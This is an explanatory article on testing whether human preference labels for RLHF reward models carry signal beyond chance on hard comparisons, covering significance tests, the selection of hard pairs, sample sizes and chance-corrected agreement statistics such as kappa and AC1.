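# Testing whether human preference labels beat chance on hard comparisons

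## What preference labels are and what it means for them to beat chance

A preference label records which of two responses to the same request a person, called a rater, chose. Developers of AI systems such as ChatGPT collect many of these labels and train models on them, because no formula can check for many of the qualities they want in a response, such as clarity or tact. Many of the choices are easy, but some are so hard that the rater is effectively guessing, and the resulting label looks like any other. Statisticians have had methods for distinguishing skill from guessing since the 1930s, and most of them work for preference labels with some adjustment.

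### From a rater's choice to a reward

The training method that uses these labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference labels and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses get higher scores.

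A rater reads a prompt and two responses to it, usually from the model in training or a closely related one, and marks the better response. Many interfaces offer a scale, such as a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". The AI company Anthropic used an eight-point scale in an early project, which forces a choice because it has no midpoint. Developers commonly reduce the ratings to binary choices before they train the reward model, so strong and slight preferences are recorded identically. Lambert points out that both responses may be wrong, since the label records only that the rater thought one was better.

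The reward model learns through a formula that statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward model gives response A the score a and response B the score b, then

P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Adding ten to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. During training, the computer adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the model's probability for the rater's choice. It is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response leads by two points, and 2.13 when it trails by two.

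If a thousand raters judged one pair and split evenly, the reward model would correctly learn to give both responses the same score, because that minimizes the penalty. But developers usually have only one label per pair, or a handful. If a pair has one label and the rater guesses A, the data records only that A won, and the penalty keeps shrinking as A's score rises further above B's.

The formula also assumes that raters perceive each response's true worth with a random error and pick whichever response seems better, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains. A more general version multiplies the score difference by a "rationality coefficient", β, which represents the rater's precision. A rater with a very high β always finds the better response, while a rater with β = 0 chooses at random whatever the scores are. The ordinary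 formula fixes β at 1, which assumes that every rater is equally precise on every pair.

### Three ways for a comparison to be hard

A hard comparison is a pair on which raters may do no better than guessing. This might happen for three different reasons.

The responses may be nearly equal. For example, two competent models asked for a very easy way to clean a showerhead will give much the same advice. That request appears in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), a study of whether AI models favour their own writing when they act as judges. The study's human raters sorted such responses into groups of indistinguishable quality, on the grounds that forcing people to name a winner between near-equals adds noise. Lambert gives a similar case from ordinary use, in which ChatGPT showed him two versions of an answer with almost the same content and asked which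 he preferred.

Or the rater may lack the expertise. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for an algorithm to find a generator of the multiplicative group of integers modulo n. One response confidently recommends the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists prime numbers and does not find generators. A rater who has never studied number theory can't tell that this is wrong, and will judge by something else. Kaufmann and colleagues report that raters tend to favour assertiveness over factual accuracy, because accuracy is hard to judge without outside help.

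The third reason is that people's values differ. In another pair that Zhang and colleagues examined, a user asks about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response rejects the premise and the other offers a list. Two raters can know the same facts about training dogs and still choose differently, without either having overlooked anything.

The Bradley–Terry formula helps distinguish these cases. With the showerhead, a − b is close to zero. With the number theory question, a − b is large, but the rater's β is close to zero. With the pet, no single pair of scores exists, because each rater has their own. All three can produce evenly split labels, and the split alone doesn't show which case it is, but what should follow from it differs a good deal between them. The number theory question has a right answer that a better-qualified rater would find, and the showerhead question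 has one too, even if it is "a tie" or "A, by a hair". Raters can get either question wrong. The pet question has no right answer unless the developer creates one by writing a policy for raters to apply.

Real comparisons often mix the three. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, asked experts, nearly all of them computer scientists, to rank long AI-written research reports. Each set of three took 45 to 50 minutes. The experts agreed less when the systems were close in quality. They also disagreed about what makes a report good. One expert's overall choices followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another gave much more weight to whether the citations supported the claims. Not all of this disagreement is error. Zhang and colleagues examined disputed pairs in two public datasets and traced over 75% of the disagreements to things like length,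 complexity or an ambiguous prompt, where either choice was reasonable.

### Repeatable, shared and right

When people say that a set of labels "carries signal", they may mean that a rater who saw the same pair again would make the same choice, that different raters make the same choice, or that the choices track the quality the developer wants training to reward. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the next.

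In an invented example, Ana and Ben each judge the same twenty pairs of answers to tax questions. Exactly one answer in each pair is correct, but neither of them knows tax law. Ana always picks the longer answer, and Ben always picks the friendlier one. When they see the same pairs a month later, both repeat all twenty choices. But the friendlier answer is also the longer one in only ten pairs, so although each judge is perfectly consistent, they agree with each other only half the time, which is the rate expected by chance.

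Suppose Ben, like Ana, always picks the longer answer. They then agree on all twenty pairs, but the longer answer is correct in only ten, so each of them is right half the time. An accountant who got eighteen pairs right would disagree with them on about half the pairs, and someone who checked only agreement would judge the accountant the least reliable of the three.

Real raters can fail at each of these points. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for people who had scored identical exchanges more than once in a public dataset. One of them had rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Survey researchers call this kind of answer a non-attitude, meaning that the person has no opinion but gives one because somebody asked. Ghafouri and colleagues also describe the opposite problem, in which one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative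 and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both may be consistent, and repeating the question will not reveal that they are measuring different things.

Agreement that comes from length also occurs in practice. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), raters picked the higher-quality output 66.9% of the time, but about two-thirds of their edge over chance was associated with length.

The claim about quality is the one that matters for training, but it is also the hardest to check because it requires independent knowledge of which response is better. For pairs like the one about the pet, that knowledge does not exist until someone decides whose values the model should follow. Researchers therefore often check only the other two claims and hope the claim about quality holds too. Those two checks are a reasonable screen because a rater whose choices are pure noise will fail them, but passing them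 does not show that the claim about quality is true.

### Testing against chance

The classic example of a test against chance comes from the statistician Ronald Fisher's *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* (1956), first published in 1935. A lady says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. The experimenter prepares eight cups, four each way, and presents them in random order. The lady knows there are four of each and has to sort them.

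Fisher starts by assuming that her choices have nothing to do with how he made the tea. This is the null hypothesis. There are 70 ways to pick four cups out of eight, and only one is entirely right, so under the null hypothesis she gets a perfect score one time in 70, or 1.4%. There are 16 ways to get three of each kind right and swap one pair, so, counting the perfect score, she does at least that well 17 times in 70, or 24%. These percentages are p-values. A p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as good as the one observed. By convention, many researchers call a result significant when its p-value is 5% or lower, so a perfect score would be significant but a score with one swap would not.

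Fisher also considers a version in which a coin toss decides how to prepare each cup. The same design works for preference labels. A rater sees eight pairs for which an expert has already established the better response, and a coin toss decides which response in each pair appears on the left. A rater with no insight gets all eight right one time in 256. The probability of getting seven or more right is 9 in 256, or 3.5%, so the test can now allow one mistake. It can't allow two, because a rater with no insight gets six or more right 14% of the time.

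Because a coin toss decides which side the better response appears on, a rater can score at chance without behaving randomly. Someone who always clicks on the left still has a 50% chance of being right on each comparison. But randomising position does not remove differences between the responses themselves. Fisher imagines a tea tasting in which all the milk-first cups also contain sugar. A taster who cannot tell which cups had milk first would still group the sweet cups together, and would get everything right half the time instead of one time in 70. Differences in length can have the same effect in preference data.

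A low p-value is evidence against the null hypothesis, but it is not the probability that the rater was guessing. It also does not measure how good the rater is. With enough labels, a rater who is right 51% of the time will beat chance convincingly and still be nearly useless. And if a hundred raters are all guessing, we should expect up to five of them to pass a 5% test by luck.

A high p-value is even easier to misread. Fisher wrote that the null hypothesis "is never proved or established, but is possibly disproved". A rater who truly picks the better response 60% of the time would be useful over thousands of labels, but would get seven or more out of eight pairs right only about 11% of the time. The test therefore has a power of 11% and misses a real signal nearly nine times out of ten. If a small test finds nothing, we still don't know whether there is a signal, and we need more data.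 Fisher shows that with twelve cups instead of eight, the lady can mix up one pair of cups and still pass, because the p-value for that result drops from 24% to 4%.

What it means to beat chance also depends on which null hypothesis the test rejects. For repeatability, the null is that a rater's second choice on a pair is unrelated to the first. For agreement, it is that one rater's choice on a pair is unrelated to another's, and for quality, that the choice is unrelated to the right answer. A test on Ana and Ben's labels from when both favored longer responses would easily reject the first two nulls but never the third.

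Another common null hypothesis is that p = 1/2, where p is the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers the second of two AI models' responses. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) compares models by testing whether p differs from 1/2. It discards ties and describes this as a best case, since including them cannot make a difference easier to detect. But p can equal 1/2 either because everyone is guessing and the labels are noise, or because the raters really disagree, with half firmly preferring one response and half firmly preferring the other.

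### How a pooled figure hides the hard part

Developers rarely see the quality of their hard comparisons separately, because they get one figure for the whole dataset. The easy pairs can keep that figure high even if the labels on the hard pairs are poor.

*ReFigBench* (2026), which tests how well AI systems can rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, shows how large the effect can be. An automated judge scored the systems' outputs, and people also chose between them. Across 2,990 comparisons in which the person had a clear preference, the judge's favourite matched the person's 72.4% of the time. Sorted by the gap between the judge's two scores, the same comparisons look like this:

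| Gap between the judge's scores | Comparisons | Match with the human choice |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 points | 306 | 46.7% |
| 2 to 5 points | 610 | 58.2% |
| 5 to 10 points | 816 | 70.2% |
| 10 points or more | 1,258 | 87.0% |

On the closest pairs, the judge and people agree no more often than they would by chance, a problem that the 72.4% figure alone doesn't reveal. The judge, the people or both could be at fault, but which one can't be determined from these figures.

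Preference data used for training shows a similar pattern. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) trained ten reward models and, for each labelled pair, averaged the gap between their scores for the preferred response and the other one. The average gap was close to zero for a substantial number of pairs and negative for some, which suggests that the label was wrong. The larger the average gap, the more often the label matched GPT-4's judgment.

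Whether this matters depends on how the developer uses the labels. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared labels from experts and ordinary crowdworkers on the same pairs. On pairs where each group was internally unanimous, the two groups still chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Yet when Jha ranked the six AI models in the dataset by win rate, the order was the same with either set of labels. Averaging over thousands of pairs can produce a stable ranking despite a good deal of noise, at least when there are few models and their win rates are far apart. But a reward model learns from individual labels, and Jha conjectures, without having tested it, that reward models therefore pick up the disagreement.

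Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models scored one response above the other by similar margins whether the raters had disagreed or agreed about the pair.

Jha grouped the pairs by the difference in quality between the two models that wrote the responses. Experts and crowdworkers disagreed about as often in every group: 48.1% of the time for the closest models and 51.4% for the furthest apart. A developer therefore can't assume that disagreements are concentrated among evenly matched models.

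## Choosing the hard comparisons and collecting enough labels

To test the labels on hard comparisons separately, a developer has to decide which comparisons are hard. Collecting the labels and then picking out the comparisons that split the raters invalidates the test.

### The one-third trap

Suppose three raters each label every comparison by tossing a coin. On average, all three agree on a quarter of the comparisons and split two to one on the rest. Three raters form three pairs, and only one pair agrees in a two-to-one split. Average agreement between pairs is therefore ¼ × 1 + ¾ × ⅓ = ½, which is chance level.

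If the developer now keeps only the split comparisons and calls them hard, agreement is exactly one third. It would be the same for expert raters, because every two-to-one split gives that figure. Someone who compares it with the 50% baseline will conclude that the raters did worse than chance, although the selection rule alone produced the number.

With two raters, a split comparison has no agreement at all. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had two people score each of 720 comparisons from −2 (A is much better) to +2 (B is much better). They called a comparison ambiguous if the two scores differed by three or more, which can only happen when the raters choose opposite responses. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 at chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. Alpha for the choice of response was 0.40 over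 all comparisons and −0.99 on the ambiguous ones, where the definition of ambiguous made a strongly negative value almost inevitable.

Discarding awkward labels misleads in the opposite direction, by making raters appear to agree more than they did. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected three to five labels per comparison for a public dataset. They measured agreement with a version of kappa, another statistic that sets chance at 0 and perfect agreement at 1. Kappa was 0.489 on the raw labels. They then kept the three most similar labels for each comparison and dropped comparisons where even those were far apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping comparisons with an average preference near zero raised it to 0.878, which they describe as a sign of good reliability. But even if five raters chose between A and B by tossing coins, at least three would always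 match, so the three most similar labels would always be unanimous. Only the 0.489 therefore measures how much the raters agreed, though the filtering may well improve the data for training.

Statisticians call this mistake circular analysis or double dipping. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) describes it as using the same data to choose what to test and then to test it. But *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* objects to a blanket ban on using data twice. It cites a narrower rule, that the problem arises when the test statistic depends on the selection criterion under the null hypothesis. For preference labels, this means that if the tested raters were guessing at random, the list of hard comparisons should be the same whatever they guessed.

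### Finding hard comparisons without the tested labels

One way to satisfy this rule is to use one group of raters to find the comparisons that split people and a second group to label them for the test. Some easy comparisons will still get in by chance. Three raters who each pick the better response 80% of the time split on 48% of comparisons. Six such raters divide evenly on only 8%, so using more raters in the first group lets in fewer easy comparisons but costs more.

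Both groups should also answer the same question. Dsouza and Kovatchev's raters scored responses individually and also chose between them, and the ambiguous items in the two formats overlapped by only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Chance probably explains some of this mismatch, since each item had only two raters.

Selecting by task type takes less work, because a developer can decide in advance to count all comparisons on, say, graduate number theory as hard. But a hard question may produce an easy comparison if one of the answers is plainly broken, and people may be unable to choose between two answers to an easy question. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two anonymous AI models. In a sample of 3,000 votes, draws were 37% more likely on the questions that GPT-4.1 rated easiest.

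Knowing where the responses came from can help in choosing hard comparisons. *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023) describes an earlier project in which researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons between summaries and 80% of the easiest. The easiest comparisons paired a human summary with a deliberately erratic machine summary. Smaller differences in source are a poor guide to difficulty, as Jha's figures for evenly and unevenly matched models showed.

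A third option is to choose comparisons by the gap between the scores that another AI model gives the two responses. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) ranks the comparisons in a public dataset by this gap. One of the smallest gaps is between two sentences about brainstorming that differ only in "into" and "to". This method finds near-equal responses easily, but the model may strongly favour one response where people don't. Zhang and colleagues tested a leading reward model on comparisons that most raters had called a tie, and on average it gave the higher-scoring response a 76% chance of winning. Where the raters agreed on a winner, the figure was only slightly higher, at 84%. Using a model trained on the labels under test would also bring back the circularity.

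Finally, a developer can choose hard comparisons by measuring how long experts take. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) draws on psychological experiments in which people chose more slowly when their preference was weak. The standard explanation is that a person accumulates evidence until it reaches a threshold, which takes longer when the evidence is weak. But time also depends on the length of the text, the person and how practiced they are. *ResponseRank* (2025) therefore treats response times as noisy and compares them only locally. The raters in *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) went from an average of 6.56 minutes per text to 5.86 as they gained experience. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) notes that the standard preference datasets do not record times, so this criterion works only for new data.

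These criteria identify different kinds of difficulty. Small score gaps identify near-equal responses, and task type identifies questions that need expertise. A first round of labels from separate raters picks up both, along with conflicts of values, but doesn't show which is which. When the budget allows, it is best to build the list from the first round and then divide it by task type. The developer should write down the selection rule before labelling starts and mix some easy comparisons into the same queue. If the raters disagree on those too, the instructions or the interface may be the problem.

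### What raters see and record

Every hard comparison needs several raters, and the data must show who gave each label. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* that evaluations often collect three to five labels per item but lack persistent identifiers for the raters. Without identifiers, nobody can check whether one careless rater produced most of the noise. The developer should also keep the individual labels after computing a majority vote.

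The response shown on the left should be randomized separately for each rater, because raters who tend to click left will otherwise agree for that reason alone. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), each of the 300 participants judged ten comparisons in random order, and the software randomized the sides each time.

Without this step, a lopsided result is hard to interpret. In the data Wang and colleagues collected, the second response won 41.6% of comparisons and the first won 36.5%. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or raters may have favoured the response they read last. In the randomised data used in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people chose the second response almost exactly half the time.

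Raters should see some comparisons again later, without warning, to test whether they repeat their choices. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation of AI models, duplicated a random 10% of its comparisons with the positions of the two responses swapped. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same comparisons again three days later, with their earlier choices hidden. A gap of days makes people less likely to remember their answers, but repeats from ten volunteers reveal little about how consistent the other raters are. It is better to give every rater some repeats and to exclude those repeats when counting independent judgments.

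The queue should also contain comparisons with gold labels, which are answers established independently of the raters. Raters should not be able to tell these comparisons from the rest, and they should be just as hard, because an easy check shows only that a rater was paying attention. If the developer plans to exclude raters, it must set the rule beforehand, and the rule must not depend on whether raters agree with each other, since removing those who disagree raises agreement even among people who are guessing.

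Ties are harder to handle. Wang and colleagues gave their raters no "equally good" option, so that they couldn't avoid choosing. Their results partly support this decision, because raters still showed a consistent preference 45.5% of the time when two responses had the same helpfulness score. But a forced choice hides the non-attitudes that Ghafouri and colleagues describe.

*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) lets raters choose A, B, "tie" or "both bad / cannot judge". The last option groups raters who have the expertise to know that both answers are wrong with raters who can't tell and may have no expertise.

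A good compromise is to ask two questions. The rater first chooses A or B, then says whether the difference was real, the responses were equally good, both were bad, or they could not tell. Every comparison then yields a binary label the developer can test, and the second answer shows which labels the raters doubted. Some evidence supports asking more than one question. In listening tests for *SAM Audio* (2025), raters who both scored each recording and stated a preference agreed with each other more than raters who did only one of these. The combined task took two minutes, twice as long as stating a preference alone.

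The interface should stay the same once the real labelling begins. Gooding and colleagues gave six experienced raters a new tool that let them highlight words and rank several summaries instead of picking one. Average kappa fell from 0.59 to 0.46, then rose to 0.52 over the last hundred items as the raters got used to the tool. If the hard comparisons had all come just after the change, they would have looked harder than they were.

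### How many judgments a test needs

The weaker the signal, the more labels it takes to find it. The simplest tests ask whether some share differs from one half, such as the share of a rater's choices that match the gold labels. If n independent judgments are all guesses, the observed share has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects guessing when the share is at least 1.96 standard deviations from one half. To get 90% power, the true share has to lie another 1.28 standard deviations beyond that line, so that only one sample in ten falls short of it. If the true share is ½ + d, then d = 3.24/(2√n), and therefore

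n ≈ 2.63/d²

Wilson Lee gives this formula in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (January 2026). For detecting a rate of 65%, it gives 117 observations, close to the estimate of about 114 in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of whether AI models favour their own medical answers.

Halving d quadruples the number of judgments needed. Testing whether raters agree more often than chance requires far more still. Two raters who each pick the better response with probability q agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability q² + (1 − q)². If q is 60%, they agree only 52% of the time.

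| Rate at which raters pick the better response | Judgments needed to test the rate against gold labels | Agreement between two such raters | Pairs of raters needed to test agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1,052 | 50.5% | 105,200 |
| 60% | 263 | 52% | 6,575 |
| 70% | 66 | 58% | 411 |

The agreement columns assume raters do equally well on every comparison and make errors independently. Real agreement is often higher, because some comparisons are easier than others and raters make the same mistakes. Even so, gold labels can save a lot of money.

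Using more raters per comparison also reduces the number of labels needed, because five raters form ten pairs while two form only one. Testing agreement at the 60% level takes 13,150 labels with two raters per comparison, but about 3,300 labels give nearly the same power with five raters on each of 660 comparisons.

Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments to estimate d. In one of his examples, 56% of 50 judgments favour one model, which implies that the full test needs 731. But the 95% margin of error on 50 judgments is about 14 points either way. The true rate could be 50%, meaning there is no preference to detect, or 70%, meaning 66 judgments would be enough. It is safer to plan for the smallest signal that would make the labels worth using.

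### When a thousand labels count as fewer

The formula counts independent judgments, and labels from the same rater are usually not independent. Some raters are better than others, so a hundred labels from one person reveal a lot about that person and much less about raters in general. The usual correction uses the intra-cluster correlation ρ, which is 0 if two labels from the same rater are no more alike than labels from different raters, and 1 if they are always the same. If each rater gives m labels, then n labels are worth

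n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose ten raters give 100 labels each and ρ is 0.05. Their 1,000 labels are then worth 168, well short of the 263 needed to detect a rate of 60%. More labels from the same ten people will never close the gap, because the total can't exceed 10/0.05 = 200. Sixteen raters with 100 labels each would be enough.

*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) takes the most cautious approach by counting each participant once, however many choices they made. Its 34 participants were enough to detect a preference rate of about 74% with 80% power. The observed rate was 62%, so the study presents the result as descriptive.

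Pandita and colleagues used simulations based on real safety and toxicity ratings to measure the effect of ignoring raters. In one dataset, the same people had labelled every comment in a batch of 20. When the simulation kept those batches together, the number of ratings needed to tell two models apart by accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. These were ratings of single texts, so the increase may not be fivefold for preference labels, though the number needed should still rise.

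Labels on the same comparison can also depend on one another. If 50 raters judge the same 20 comparisons and all of them always pick the longer response, they produce 1,000 labels but only 20 independent chances for the longer response to be the better one. By luck alone, it will be better in at least 14 of the 20 about 6% of the time, and the labels will then be at least 70% accurate. A test that treats the labels as independent would put the probability of getting such high accuracy by chance at far less than one in a billion. So a test against gold labels needs many different comparisons as well as many raters.

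### How often real contests are this close

Lee applied the formula to existing data from Chatbot Arena, where 34 pairs of models had at least 200 votes each after he removed ties. In six of those pairs (17.6%), the vote was within ten points of an even split. Their median distance from an even split was 7.2 points, which takes about 506 votes to detect. Popular match-ups tend to be clearer, so less popular ones may well be closer.

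On a similar site for computer code, 27 of 66 pairs of models (41%) were within ten points of an even split, even though users could run the programs before voting. But Lee included pairs with as few as ten votes, so some of those 27 may not be close. A model that people prefer 70% of the time will still win only four to six of ten votes about a third of the time.

Ties increase the number of labels needed. When Lee counted each tie as half a vote for each side, the votes needed for a relatively close Arena contest, at the tenth percentile of the gaps, rose from 186 to 300. He also found more ties in close contests, with a median of 21.1% against 11.4% overall. Tang and colleagues found almost no link between ties and the closeness of two models' ratings. Both may be right, because Lee measured closeness by the votes between two particular models and Tang and colleagues measured it by overall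 ratings. A tie is an unreliable sign of a hard comparison, because it may only mean that both answers were correct.

Lee studied whether a two-stage scheme could reduce the number of votes needed. The scheme samples every type of prompt, then collects the remaining votes only on the types with the largest gaps. He proved that when the signal is spread thinly over all types, no such scheme does substantially better than allocating votes in proportion to how common each type is. He found the same when he replayed real Chatbot Arena votes, and the screening sometimes made results worse. On MT-Bench, a fixed set of test questions, average power rose only from 6.7% to 8.1%. The scheme does avoid double dipping, because the final test uses only the votes from the second stage.

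Lee's study is about differences between models, however, so his percentages are not the share of comparisons that are hard. Two models can tie overall even if raters agree on every prompt, because each model clearly wins half of them. By the same formula, detecting a 60–40 preference on a single comparison would take 263 raters. Few developers will pay for that many, so in practice most have to pool many hard comparisons and test them together.

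## How much agreement guessing would produce

Pure guessing can produce raw agreement of anywhere from 25% to 75%, depending on the order in which raters see the responses, how they can record ties and what the developer compares their votes with. So 50%, the rate at which two raters tossing coins would agree, is often the wrong chance baseline.

### One table, several coefficients

Suppose Rosa and Tom judge the same 100 comparisons.

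| | Tom chose A | Tom chose B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa chose A | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Rosa chose B | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The two raters made the same choice on 70 of the 100 comparisons (50 + 20), so their raw agreement is 70%. With three or more raters, raw agreement is the share of rater pairs that made the same choice.

Most other measures rescale this figure:

coefficient = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

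*Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* explains the formula by supposing that some agreements are lucky and the rest come from knowledge. If we set the lucky ones aside, the coefficient is the share of the remaining cases on which the raters agree. But nobody can see which agreements were lucky, so each coefficient relies on an assumption about how people guess. For Rosa and Tom, the assumptions give these results:

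| Coefficient | How it estimates chance agreement | Chance agreement | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Each rater guesses at their own rate: 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 | 54% | 0.35 |
| Fleiss' kappa | Everyone guesses at the pooled rate of 65% A: 0.65² + 0.35² | 54.5% | 0.34 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | As for Fleiss' kappa, with a small-sample correction | 54.3% | 0.34 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 2 × 0.65 × 0.35 | 45.5% | 0.45 |
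| Fixed baseline | Everyone guesses 50–50 | 50% | 0.40 |

Cohen's kappa only works for two raters. Fleiss' kappa works for any number, and Krippendorff's alpha also allows missing labels and rating scales, where it can count close ratings as a small disagreement. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* describes the statistician Kilem Gwet's objection that kappa estimates chance agreement from all the ratings, although many of them were not guesses. AC1 grew out of this objection. Its chance term never exceeds 50% and falls as the votes become more lopsided. The fixed baseline is the simplest option, and Kendall's u, the subject of Real Statistics' *Kendall’s coefficient of agreement u for paired comparisons*, is equivalent to using it.

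Cohen's kappa is slightly higher than Fleiss' here because Rosa and Tom choose A at different rates. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Nominal Scales* (2012) points out this effect, which can give raters with different habits a higher score than raters with similar ones.

Many researchers describe their results with a scale by Landis and Koch, which *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* reproduces. On this scale, values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair" and values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate". Rosa and Tom's agreement is therefore fair by kappa and moderate by AC1. Landis and Koch acknowledged that the cut-offs were arbitrary.

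### When 90% agreement is no better than chance

Kappa can be close to zero even when raters' labels usually match. In *BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions and answers in Bangla, two raters checked question–answer pairs and each marked 95.0% of them "agree". Their labels matched on 90.4% of pairs. Two raters who each chose "agree" at random 95% of the time would be expected to match on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%, so kappa was −0.011, while AC1 was 0.894.

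The kappa is low because the raters rarely withheld approval from the same pairs. Each withheld approval from 5% of the pairs, but the published figures imply that both did so for only about 0.2%. If they had chosen independently, the expected overlap would be 0.25%. So the raters agreed that most of the data was fine, but there is no sign that they agreed on which pairs were bad.

In small samples, one disagreement can be enough to bring kappa down to zero. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports an attribute on which two raters agreed on the scores of 13 of 14 models, but kappa was 0.00 because nearly all the scores were identical.

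Researchers disagree about which statistic to use in such cases. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends AC1 when one answer makes up more than 60% of the total. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) favors kappa. It compares the stages at which OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models fail when recommending products, and finds that the stages match in 95.1% of cases. Because over 96% of each company's failures were at the first stage, chance alone would produce 93.0% agreement. The paper calls the resulting kappa of 0.29 more honest than the raw figure.

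AC1 has a serious flaw as a test for guessing, because it can be high even when both raters are guessing. Two raters who independently click the left response 90% of the time, without reading either one, agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of comparisons if both see the same order. Kappa is correctly 0, but AC1 is 0.78. Menzner and Leidner (2026) warn in *Multi-Label Agreement* that both AC1 and the fixed baseline can be positive for raters like these.

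For preference labels, different corrections for chance agreement usually give similar results if neither option wins too often. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), pairs of raters agreed on 72.1% of their choices between responses, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.421, close to the 0.442 that a fixed 50% baseline would give. When the same raters answered a yes-or-no question about whether a response was complete, they said yes only 11.8% of the time, and kappa was 0.411 while AC1 was 0.846.

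### Let the experiment choose the baseline

According to Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, nearly everyone rejects raw agreement on its own, but experts disagree about what should replace it. Experts also disagree about how to estimate chance agreement, including whether the estimate should depend on the number of categories, how lopsided the answers are or how difficult the task is.

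With preference labels, the developer can avoid much of this argument by randomising which response appears on the left, separately for each rater. Two raters who habitually click left will then choose the same response only half the time, however strong their habit. The experiment's design sets the baseline at 50%, so the developer doesn't need to estimate it from the votes.

If both raters see the responses in the same order and tend to pick the same side, the agreement expected from guessing rises with the strength of that tendency. Two raters who guess, each picking the left response 70% of the time, agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of comparisons. If one instead picks the right response 70% of the time, they agree on only 42%.

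Raters vary in how much they favour the first or second response. de Langis and colleagues found no such preference among their participants (p = 0.593). All three AI judges in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* favoured the second response, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time. The judges agreed with each other on about 80% of comparisons and with people on about 70%. If all of them had guessed, choosing the second response 60% of the time, they would have agreed on about 52% of comparisons, so this bias cannot explain much of their agreement.

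Correcting for how often each *system* wins is riskier. Suppose a developer compares a new model with an old one, and the new model's response really is better every time. Two good raters each pick it 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 82% of comparisons, and their table looks exactly like that of the two left-clickers:

| | Second rater: new model | Second rater: old model |
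|---|---|---|
| First rater: new model | 81 | 9 |
| First rater: old model | 9 | 1 |

Kappa is again 0, because the formula treats the new model's win rate as a guessing habit and subtracts the agreement that habit would produce. But with randomised sides, a guesser couldn't know which response came from the new model. If the developer instead tosses a coin in each comparison to decide which response to call A, the same votes give a kappa of (0.82 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.64.

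The kappa of 0 shows only that the raters do not agree about which comparisons are exceptions to the new model's general superiority. This matters to a developer who wants a reward model to learn more from the labels than "prefer the new model". But it is not evidence that the raters were guessing. To test for guessing, 50% agreement is the right baseline.

Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main chance model in advance and reporting raw agreement and at least one alternative model alongside it. Otherwise, a developer could too easily calculate several coefficients and publish only the most flattering one. A value above zero still needs a significance test, whichever coefficient the developer chooses.

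### Majorities that include the rater

Developers often judge a rater by how often they match the majority. If the majority includes the rater's own vote, guessing produces high agreement. Three raters who toss coins are unanimous a quarter of the time, so all three match the majority. The rest of the time, two of the three match it. On average, a rater who guesses therefore matches the majority ¼ × 1 + ¾ × ⅔ = 75% of the time.

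If five raters guess at random between two options, a given rater is in the majority whenever at least two of the other four agree with them, which happens 11 times in 16. With seven raters, at least three of the other six must agree, which happens 42 times in 64.

| Raters in the majority vote | Match expected from a guesser | Kappa if the developer assumes 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 0.50 |
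| 5 | 68.75% | 0.38 |
| 7 | 65.6% | 0.31 |

A coin-tosser on a panel of three thus earns a "moderate" kappa.

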